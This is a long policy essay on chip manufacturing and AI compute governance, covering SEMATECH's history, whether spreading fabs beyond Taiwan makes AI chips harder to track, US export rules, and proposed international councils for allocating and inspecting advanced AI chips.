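Governments have also tried to spread know-how by paying competitors to do research together. The best-studied example is SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987 after Japanese companies had overtaken them in world sales. Its members had about 80% of American chip manufacturing capacity, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019).

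Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and the Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year. More than half of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from the members. Foreign companies could not join.

SEMATECH planned to develop manufacturing methods in its own experimental fab. But the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it could not easily imitate mass production because its rules forbade selling chips, and that members were reluctant to send their best engineers. It turned to helping American equipment makers, and its budget for this grew from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Three members left over the next two years, complaining about the change. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, was happier and believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million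 through better yields and efficiency.

Economists disagree about what the public money achieved. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH members' research spending with that of other American chip companies. They estimated that membership led the companies to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, and concluded that SEMATECH had mainly saved them from duplicating one another's work. If so, the companies had good reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves.

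In their model, 14 members of equal size pay dues and the government matches the total, so each dollar a member pays gives it access to $28 of research. Joining is worthwhile if a dollar of shared research is worth more to a member than about 4 cents of its own research. Without the government match, the threshold is about 7 cents.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) found substantial errors in the numbers Irwin and Klenow reported. When Flamm and Wang added more companies and years, the estimates varied widely. They agree that members probably cut their research somewhat, but argue that this does not settle whether the subsidy was justified. They consider the strongest evidence of SEMATECH's value to be that its members kept paying, and paid more than before, after the subsidy ended in 1996. This shows that the members found it useful, but not that they would have started it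 without public money.

It is also hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed to the American industry's recovery, because the 1986 trade agreement with Japan probably helped too. Irwin and Klenow's memory study estimated that the agreement had roughly the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs for two generations of DRAM. SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*, Intel, Samsung and TSMC had all left by 2015, when SEMATECH stopped operating independently.

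SEMATECH's members already had fabs, engineers and customers, and they used the consortium to get better equipment. Shared lines such as imec's can likewise help companies like ASML and Tokyo Electron improve their equipment, but a newcomer still has to gain experience from volume production.

### What AI could speed up

AI might reduce the need for experienced engineers. Chipmakers already use machine learning to sort images of defects and to predict when a machine will drift out of adjustment. More capable systems could search the records of thousands of wafers for the cause of a fault, which would help most in a new fab with few experts. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because chipmakers keep their yield data secret.

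AI could help engineers choose better tests, but they would still have to try each fix on real wafers, and AI can't make those wafers move through the fab much faster. If a wafer takes three months to finish, engineers can run only about four complete tests a year in sequence, though they can run many in parallel and check some changes after a few steps. TSMC also has far more production data than any newcomer, so AI could extend its lead.

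Exyte recommends building a detailed computer model of a fab so that engineers can find mistakes before workers pour concrete. Exyte sells this kind of service, but the idea is sensible for a building with more than 50,000 connections between machines and pipes or cables. It could save some of the 11 extra months that construction takes in the United States, though workers would still have to install every connection by hand.

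## Whether more producing countries make AI chips harder to control

Governments pay for fabs outside Taiwan so that the supply of chips can survive a blockade, a war or an earthquake. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI want governments to know where every new AI chip goes and to be able to stop production if AI becomes too dangerous. These aims conflict because fabs in six countries are harder to disable than fabs on one island, but they are also harder to monitor, and more governments have to agree to shut them down.

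### Barnett's case for keeping producers few

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest argument for keeping chip production concentrated. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to, and what might remove that option.

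His plan focuses on training AI models because controlling their use is much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI processors, but a few can run it afterwards. Anyone who has the model's files can copy them, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. Governments would therefore have to prevent dangerous training runs by limiting the computing power each run may use. They would enforce the limit by moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and making sure that new chips went only there.

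Barnett thinks governments can track new chips because a few fabs make nearly all of the high-end ones, and few companies supply HBM or EUV machines. He expects this to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. He bases his plan on a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), under which inspectors would follow chips from the logic and memory fabs through testing and packaging to a declared data centre.

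If chip production spread too widely for governments to track, Barnett thinks they would struggle to regain control. That seems right, because a fab can run for decades, its engineers keep their skills, and a government that has spent billions on it won't readily close it. Untracked production would also make other problems worse. For example, a more efficient training method is more dangerous when people can use it on unmonitored chips. Nobody can say in advance how much spread is too much, so Barnett wants governments to use export controls early to stop chipmaking equipment from reaching more countries.

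### Controls inside the chip

Some proposed controls would be built into the chip. A circuit could count the chip's calculations, or stop it working unless a regulator renewed its licence. Servers at known locations could also check roughly where a chip was by timing its replies to their messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware, including these, and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

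Governments could fairly easily get such circuits into most new AI chips as long as a few companies design and make nearly all of those chips. A buyer could avoid the circuits if many foundries were willing to make chips without them. Ansari calls this the "concentration dependency".

He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide use. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari expects producers to remain concentrated enough until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, which leaves little time.

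The dates are rough and depend mainly on how soon developers can train large models across many scattered sites and how soon countries under export restrictions, especially China, can build their own advanced fabs. New fabs in Arizona or Kumamoto would have little effect on either. The circuits are also part of the chip's design, so Nvidia's chips would still contain them if Nvidia moved production from Tainan to Phoenix.

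### What relying on concentration costs

Concentrated chip production leaves control with very few governments. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a foreign government switch the chips off. They have recent reason to be suspicious, because in June 2026 the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and the suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to Casteels (2026) in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. Few countries would join a treaty that seemed to extend this power to chips.

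A rival might not trust the chips either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a data centre where the United States and China could check each other's work. Both countries would need to be sure that no company in the supply chain, including TSMC and Nvidia, had built in a secret weakness. A second, independent foundry might help, because inspectors could run the same work on chips from both foundries and compare the results.

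A blockade of Taiwan would cut the supply of new AI chips, which some people who want restraint might welcome, but it would also make governments rush to build fabs at home, probably with little thought for inspectors. Barnett himself notes that a war between the United States and China would make negotiating an agreement infeasible. A gradual move to allied countries might leave more of the industry under observation than a sudden rush to replace Taiwan's production.

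Countries that can't buy chips also have more reason to make them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement to stop the spread of advanced chips but accepts that it would encourage smuggling and domestic supply chains. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while lax ones are easy to evade. The model doesn't show how strict controls on China would have to be before they backfired, and China had set out to build its own industry well before the American controls of October 2022.

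Experts disagree on how far China is behind the United States in chip equipment. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven*, an account of a discussion held by a Washington think tank, reports that several participants thought the gap was closer to two years than ten. Some thought China was a decade behind in EUV or an alternative to it.

China's exclusion is an argument for loosening export controls or offering China chips in return for inspections, but not for building more fabs in Arizona or Hokkaido, since those would not reduce China's wish for its own.

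### More sites, more firms and more states

How a new fab affects control of AI chips depends on who runs it and whether its host government accepts inspections. People on both sides of the debate often talk about fabs "spreading" without making these distinctions.

| Change | Example | Tracking new chips | Other effects on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing company opens another site | TSMC in Arizona | one more place to inspect, but the same company's records | the host country depends less on imports |
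| A new company learns to make advanced chips | Rapidus in Japan | new records and staff to check | another company could pass on the technology |
| A country outside an agreement gains production | a Chinese fab, if China refused to join | inspectors can't enter | members can only restrict its supplies |

TSMC's Arizona fabs hardly change how difficult it is to track chips, because they copy its Taiwanese processes and serve many of the same customers. Rapidus, in Japan, makes the technology harder to contain because it is another company that could one day license its process or lose engineers to a competitor abroad. Japanese inspectors could still count its chips.

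Production outside an agreement is far more serious, even in small amounts. The first phase of TSMC's 3 nm fab in Kumamoto is small, but on the assumptions used earlier it could make about 120,000 AI processors a month. A fab of this size in a country that refused inspections could make Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 processors in under four weeks, if the country could also get memory and packaging. The concentration index is a poor guide to this danger because the fab's share of world capacity would be tiny.

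Which countries would be outside an agreement depends on politics. Barnett imagines an agreement built around the United States and China, in which case inspectors would also visit Chinese fabs. No agreement could work if the United States refused to join, because most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. Fabs in Arizona therefore make little difference to whether an agreement can start.

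Domestic chip production could make it easier for a country to leave an international agreement. Today, an American government that broke an agreement would risk losing chips from Taiwan. With enough fabs, packaging plants and memory production at home, it could carry on without them for some time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes that members may sell one another AI chips, but it requires consensus on its executive council for sales of chipmaking equipment, partly because the buyer might later withdraw. Domestic production would protect a country from a blockade, but it would also protect it from punishment for breaking an agreement, and I see no way to design a fab that provides only the first protection.

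### What stays scarce when fabs spread

New fabs don't create new suppliers of EUV machines. ASML makes around 70 a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, whereas companies have produced about 20 million advanced AI chips. The machines are therefore easier to track than the chips. In July 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. Casteels reports that ASML denied this and said it could account for every installed machine from the data the machines send back.

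Counting EUV machines would still miss some AI chips, because Chinese fabs already make AI processors with older DUV machines, though at lower yields. Once ASML has delivered a machine, governments can withhold only the parts and maintenance it needs.

As a second check, inspectors could compare HBM sales with the number of AI processors that packaging plants report. If each processor needs eight stacks of HBM, anyone secretly making 100,000 processors would need 800,000 stacks from the three HBM makers. More logic fabs wouldn't weaken this check, but a new HBM maker might. CXMT of China, which already makes ordinary DRAM, is a plausible fourth supplier.

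Packaging is likely to become less concentrated. Inspectors can now best match processors with memory at TSMC's packaging plants, but they will have more companies to check once Amkor and others open their American plants.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say they think the supply chain as a whole is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. They also consider secret fabs for leading AI chips infeasible for now, because they are too large and complex. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for restraint on AI, so they have no obvious reason to play down the danger.

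Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about chips that already exist. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for all but about a million of the rest. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by its cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building. Even a site with tens of thousands might escape detection if its owner tried to hide it. One more well-monitored fab adds little to the problem of untracked chips.

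Better training methods could matter more than the number of fabs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 processors to train today would take about 400 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). TSMC takes about that long to bring a new leading-edge fab in Arizona into production. Barnett's plan would therefore restrict some AI research. Without such restrictions, keeping production concentrated would gain only a few years.

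### Regulating AI through ASML

If ASML remains the only supplier of EUV machines, governments might try to regulate AI through it, however many fabs there are. *The EU Could Hold AI Capabilities Development Hostage If…*, an online post, points out that the EU could halt exports of these machines and of the Zeiss optics inside them. Others have suggested that ASML could service only foundries whose AI chips go to companies that follow certain safety rules.

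The selective rule would need a long chain of checks, with ASML getting assurances from TSMC, TSMC from Nvidia, and Nvidia from whoever owned the data centre. TSMC already looks at the progress of its customers' data centres, but it doesn't control who rents the processors. The penalty would also affect much more than AI chips, because a foundry that lost its maintenance would stop making phone and laptop processors too. Belfield cites a 2024 estimate that the best AI chips were less than 1% of all chips made below 7 nm, though the share has probably risen since.

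Europe would also have to withstand American pressure. Dylan, a former policy official at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the 2022–2024 talks on selling DUV machines to China. The United States could have blocked the sales itself under its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. None of the former American officials said they held off because they feared Dutch retaliation. They mostly said they wanted to preserve good relations with allies. The outcome fits their account, since the Netherlands did adopt controls on the sales, though former officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them.

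Dylan concludes that a country gains real leverage from a chokepoint only if the stronger power can't replace it, would lose more from a cutoff than the weaker country would, and can't win by retaliating elsewhere. ASML clearly meets only the first condition. It makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and Europe provided less than 1% of its revenue in 2025, according to Casteels.

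Blackman (2026) reports in *ASML's warning for Europe* that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues no region has a large enough share of the AI supply chain to get its way just by deciding who receives chips. He has a commercial interest in fewer controls, but the Dutch experience supports him. Controls on ASML's sales have worked when Washington and The Hague agreed. The ban on EUV sales to China, in place since 2019, has severely limited the country's output of advanced chips. Europe could probably use ASML to help enforce an AI agreement that the United States supported, but not to impose one on American companies.

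### Which countries could have fabs

Barnett's recommendation would allow some new fabs. He would prefer the supply chain to stay concentrated, but says governments should "at a minimum" let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept inspections later. Most of the projects in this debate could meet that condition. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands already accept international nuclear inspections and have close ties to the United States. The United States is less certain to accept inspectors, but an agreement would need its consent anyway.

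The main disagreement is over countries whose future policy is harder to predict. A fab may run for thirty years, much longer than anyone can forecast a government's views on AI. India and Israel have joined Pax Silica, for example, but neither has signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Barnett's test would probably count against a leading-edge fab in India, even though the fab would help protect the world's chip supply from a blockade of Taiwan.

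For the fabs that allies are already building, governments could reduce the conflict by subsidizing only owners who agree to record every AI processor and where it goes, in a form that inspectors could later check. Fabs already track each wafer to help engineers improve yields, so the extra cost should be small. Companies would probably object more to showing those records to foreign inspectors, because the number of good dies on each wafer is among their most valuable secrets.

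## How an international council could govern access to advanced chips

No international body decides who gets advanced AI chips. The US government controls much of the access by granting or refusing export licences. Allied governments control sales of the machines that make chips, and companies such as Nvidia and TSMC choose among customers when they can't supply them all. Several researchers have proposed shared rules instead, and some would set up a council to run them.

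### Who decides now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese company that wants an Nvidia processor from a fab in Taiwan needs the US government's permission.

BIS has used this power in very different ways within two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Taiwan and New Zealand, were exempt. Buyers in many other countries could expect approval only up to a national cap, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors over three years. The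 rule was in effect one government's plan for allocating chips worldwide, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

President Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a processor two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and the sales could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans. These conditions also allocate chips by giving American buyers priority.

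Nvidia and the Chinese government could still stop the sales. China restricted imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, and around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in one quarter. Nvidia gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

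### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. A 2023 rule had banned exports "for" companies with headquarters in China but did not mention renting.

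A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Russia or about 20 other places. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

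The limit is strict, since training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 in each of several unconnected data centres. That loophole will matter more if developers learn to train large models across separate data centres.

BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Foundries need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips if BIS has not cleared the company that designed them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this will disrupt Israeli designers who don't already have approval. Singapore and Israel were among the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, but signing did not exempt either of them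 from these rules.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends nothing to the customer. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it authority over such services. It now says its 2023 rule already banned the practice.

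Congress may soon limit the president's discretion too. According to Eastland, two more chip bills are set to join the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that one would require location tracking for advanced processors, and the other would let Congress block export licences for countries such as China. A president who wanted to offer China chips under an international agreement would then need Congress to go along.

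### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed the broadest of the shared systems. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, took the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they control most of the supply chain. Most other countries could join if they accepted the conditions.

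Each member would commit to regulating the most capable AI systems, sharing the benefits of AI, and helping to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Members would negotiate safety standards, and each government would then write them into its own law. Inspectors from a central organisation would check whether it had done so, and members would also review one another, as governments already do with rules against money laundering. A government that failed these checks could be expelled and lose access to AI chips and software.

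Countries without fabs would get more from this plan than from the others. O'Keefe suggests subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants recipient countries to help design these benefits from the start, but warns that a country might take them and then leave. That risk is a good reason to offer computing time instead of chips, because a data centre's operator can cut off a customer in minutes, while 20,000 processors would be hard to take back.

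O'Keefe admits that his plan works best if private companies develop AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that is building its own advanced AI, or depends on a national champion, would have reasons to regulate leniently. He also expects the plan to be hard to fund, a common problem in arms control.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a narrower proposal, which ties chip exports to inspections. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that failed to meet the standards. Belfield copied this arrangement from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards.

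The agreement would need only a few founding members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would introduce it in four phases:

1. Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identifier, and companies report each transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
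3. New chips must have built-in security features, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members stop selling large quantities to countries that do not meet the agency's standards, and resume once they do.

For a country without fabs, the main benefit is permission to buy chips. This would help less during a shortage, because Nvidia would still decide whom to supply first. The agency would also have to promote research and share benefits, but Belfield says much less than O'Keefe about what countries would receive.

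A country that cheated would lose access to new chips. Belfield thinks this would be an effective punishment because chips quickly go out of date and are hard to stockpile. It would also take effect slowly. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, as in the earlier stockpile example, a country cut off from new ones would still have about a third of its computing value after three years (0.7³ = 0.34). The threat might deter a government from cheating over a decade, but it could not stop a dangerous training run due to finish next month.

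### A production registry and quotas

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for governments to pause the training of dangerous AI. Chip tracking would start at the fab. Every company that made AI chips above a certain performance level would tell an international body how many it had made, their specifications and who had bought them. Inspectors would compare these reports with the fab's production logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase records, and some of their visits would be unannounced.

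Governments would use the registry to spot suspicious patterns and refuse export licences, but the registry itself wouldn't block sales. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose production quotas, which producing countries would agree among themselves and divide between their chipmakers. A "Global AI Oversight Council" under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide which chips to control and how many each type of buyer could have. Companies that broke the rules could face fines or lose their production licences or access to lithography machines and design software.

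The proposal offers countries without fabs little except some help paying for inspections. They would benefit if limits on AI prevented a catastrophe, but so would countries that never joined.

The registry would be the easiest part of the three proposals to set up, because the companies already keep most of the records. Quotas would be much harder, because the United States, Japan and the EU are paying companies to build more fabs, and a quota would leave some of that new capacity idle.

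### Who joins and what they decide

A council of producers could start quickly and enforce its decisions, since its members control the supply. But other countries would have little reason to let its inspectors into their data centres. A council open to every state would have more legitimacy, but would probably be slower and give votes to governments that want the controls to fail. A United Nations council could not seat Taiwan as a state. The governments' meeting attached to the World Semiconductor Council avoids this problem by admitting Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei", so it may be a better starting point.

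Members would also have to decide how much power to give up. A registry would only require them to share information. If members could veto one another's sales, each government would have to wait for the others before approving an export. Allocation would take the most power away, because companies would have to sell chips to customers they hadn't chosen. It would also need funding. A country given the right to buy 20,000 processors at $20,000 each would need $400 million, plus a data centre and perhaps 30 megawatts of electricity.

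### How voting rules would divide 500,000 chips

Suppose the world makes 10 million AI chips a year and a council reserves 5%, or 500,000, for countries without fabs. Five of the council's 30 members are producers (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines), and the other 25 are possible recipients. An equal split would give each recipient 20,000 chips, slightly more than the yearly average under the Biden administration's caps.

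If decisions must be unanimous, any member can block them, so the result depends on what happens when the council doesn't reach a decision. If the chips go back on the open market, a producing country whose companies want them gains by voting no. If each recipient instead gets 20,000 chips automatically, none will accept less, so a country of two million people would keep getting as many as a country of 200 million.

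The council could instead weight votes by each member's role in production. Suppose the United States has 40 votes, Taiwan 20 and the other three producers 10 each, while the 25 recipients share the last 10. Decisions need 67 of the 100 votes. The United States can block any decision, since everyone else has only 60 votes. With Taiwan and one other producer, it has 70, enough to send the whole reserve to countries where American cloud companies have data centres. The recipients couldn't stop this even if they all voted together.

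With one vote per member and a simple majority, 16 recipients could award themselves 31,250 chips each and leave the other nine recipients with none. The five producers would have to supply the chips even if they all voted against the plan. They could offer a few of the 16 aid or investment in return for their votes.

The council could also require separate majorities of producers and recipients. Neither group could then act alone, and no single member could block a decision.

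| Voting rule | Who can block a decision | Who can take the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | any member | nobody alone, but each can demand something for its vote |
| Weighted votes, 67 of 100 | the United States, or Taiwan and two other producers | the United States, Taiwan and one other producer |
| One member, one vote | any 15 members | any 16 recipients |
| Separate majorities | three producers or 13 recipients | three producers and 13 recipients together |

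Separate majorities are the best of these rules, but 13 recipients could still make a deal with three producers and take about 38,500 chips each. Members could prevent this by writing a formula for the shares into the charter, based, for example, on population and whether a country has passed its inspections. They would then vote only on changes to the formula, which could require a larger majority, instead of arguing over the shares every year.

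Companies could also gain control of the reserve after the vote. A government without enough engineers or electricity might rent its 20,000 chips to whoever paid most, possibly a large foreign AI company. The council would need to require that local users get a share of the computing time.

### Why a chokepoint is a veto

Suppose the council votes 29 to 1 to deliver the reserve, with Taiwan voting against. If Taiwan's government refuses to let the chips leave, the other members can't deliver any made in Taiwan. The United States could refuse export licences for almost all the chips, wherever TSMC or Samsung made them. Both vetoes would work at once, even if the charter gave neither government a special vote.

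Other chokepoints would work more slowly or less completely. South Korean companies supply 83% of high-bandwidth memory. If South Korea stopped exporting it, other countries could make only about 1.7 million AI chips a year instead of 10 million, assuming Micron could not expand and each chip needed the same amount of memory. The reserve would then be 29% of those chips, and the other producers would be unlikely to give up that many. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing fabs could keep filling the reserve until they ran short of spare parts.

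A charter can attach more serious consequences to using these vetoes, but it can't remove them. Taiwan needs Dutch machines, ASML needs light sources from California, and American designers need Taiwanese fabs, so retaliation could hurt any of these governments. The United States has the least to fear, as its dispute with the Netherlands over ASML suggests. It might be better to give the main producers a formal veto that they must use openly and explain, since they would have an informal one anyway.

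### Inspecting fabs without taking their secrets

Inspectors would want to know a fab's yield, the share of its dies that work, but chipmakers guard this figure closely. Suppose a fab makes 16.7 million AI dies a year and reports a 60% yield, or 10 million working chips. If the true yield were 66%, the fab could secretly sell another million chips, and an inspector who only counted wafers would not notice.

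Inspectors could compare packaging output with memory sales, as described earlier, instead of asking foundries for their yields. The council would then also need figures from the memory makers, but these might be less sensitive than the yields.

Checks at data centres can be light. If 1% of the chips at a site were not in the registry, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Belfield suggests inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks, partly because of the experience of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

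Technical safeguards won't satisfy everyone. TSMC would worry that an inspector might later work for Samsung, and the American government would worry about spies. The council could let each company reject individual inspectors, as states can with IAEA inspectors, and ban inspectors from working for chipmakers for several years after they leave. It would also need patience, since the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not have its present model agreement for inspections until the early 1970s.

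### Penalties

Expulsion is a strong threat against a country that imports its chips, but a much weaker one against a producer. A council that expelled South Korea would cut its members off from most of their supply of memory chips. For producers, the council therefore needs smaller penalties that other members would be willing to impose, such as fines, loss of a vote or more frequent inspections. Fines on the company responsible might work better, because they would not require members to punish a government they depend on.

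The council also needs penalties for importers that stop short of expulsion. If it could only expel, it would probably overlook small violations, and governments would learn that they could get away with them. The council could first withhold the next delivery from the reserve, then stop new sales of the best chips, and resume both once inspectors were satisfied. North Korea shows the risk of relying on expulsion alone. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

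### Precedents for sharing and withholding technology

The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows how much exporters can do without a treaty or inspectors. Several governments formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The group now has 48 members, who agree on lists of sensitive goods and then license their own exports. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who agree not to make the same sale without consulting it first. Chip exporters could adopt this rule at almost no cost. It would also be easier to enforce for chips than for nuclear goods, because Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

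The group decides by consensus, but in practice a large power seems better able to block a decision than a small country. In 2008 the United States won an exemption for India despite objections from smaller members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. China has kept India from joining since 2016.

The IAEA's fuel bank is a closer model for the 500,000 reserved chips. Donors gave $150 million for the bank, which has held low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019, roughly enough to start one large reactor. A country can buy uranium from it at the market price if the country's normal supply fails and its inspection record is clean. The agency's director general checks these conditions, so the members don't need to vote on each request. A chip reserve with fixed conditions would avoid most of the bargaining in the example above.

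Unlike uranium, chips lose value in storage. A reserve of 500,000 processors at $20,000 each would cost $10 billion and, if it depreciated by 30% a year, would lose $3 billion in value in the first year. A council would do better to run the processors in its own data centres and let eligible countries use them. If a country's usual supply failed, the council could give it more computing time the same day. The host countries could switch the data centres off, so the council would want to spread them across several countries.

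Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose joint ownership. Under a 1970 treaty they founded Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments must approve any transfer of Urenco's technology to another country. Joint ownership did not prevent theft, however. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, copied the company's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons.

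Allied governments could own a fab in the same way, with each entitled to a share of its chips. This would be a stronger guarantee than Pax Silica's promise to "endeavor" to provide access. But a fab needs more continual help from whoever developed its process than an enrichment plant does. If TSMC supplied the process, the owners would need TSMC's cooperation for every new generation of chips.

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto an exception for a sensitive export. Members still cheated, or failed to stop companies that did. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress later punished both companies with trade sanctions.

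After the Cold War, CoCom's members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, including Russia. Members cannot veto each other's individual sales, but they need consensus to change the list of controlled goods, and Russia has obstructed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. CoCom's members, by contrast, agreed on which countries to keep technology from, which helped them accept its vetoes.

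O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could start as a modern CoCom. The Europeans might be interested, since Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, has offered to coordinate more closely with Washington "on an equal footing", according to Xinhua. But if members had equal vetoes, they could block American decisions too. The Netherlands, for example, could have blocked Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Congress seems unlikely to accept such vetoes soon, since it is trying to impose its own rules on ASML.

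### Cartels, American power and China

A council that limited how many chips the world could make would be a cartel. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite OPEC, the oil exporters' group, as a model for their quotas. The quotas would raise prices and could make TSMC and Nvidia more profitable. A registry would not limit production, though competing companies could use detailed production figures to coordinate their prices. The council should therefore keep each company's figures secret and publish only totals. A 5% reserve would not reduce production either, but it would leave fewer chips for other buyers.

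The objection about American dominance is harder to answer, because the United States would be the most powerful member under any voting rule. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Washington might accept some limits in return for better information. To enforce the November rule, it has to know who really owns the customers of data centres in Malaysia or Brazil, and local authorities can find that out more easily than BIS. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The United States could offer such countries several months' notice of new restrictions and a chance to object before they take effect. This concession would be modest, but it would differ from the handling of the November rule, which took effect within days of its release and on which BIS is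 only now taking public comments.

China would probably not be a founding member. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of hostility between the American and Chinese governments, China's objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. He argues that his agreement would at least let China buy advanced chips if it accepted inspections. China may no longer find that tempting, since it has been turning away chips that the United States was willing to sell.

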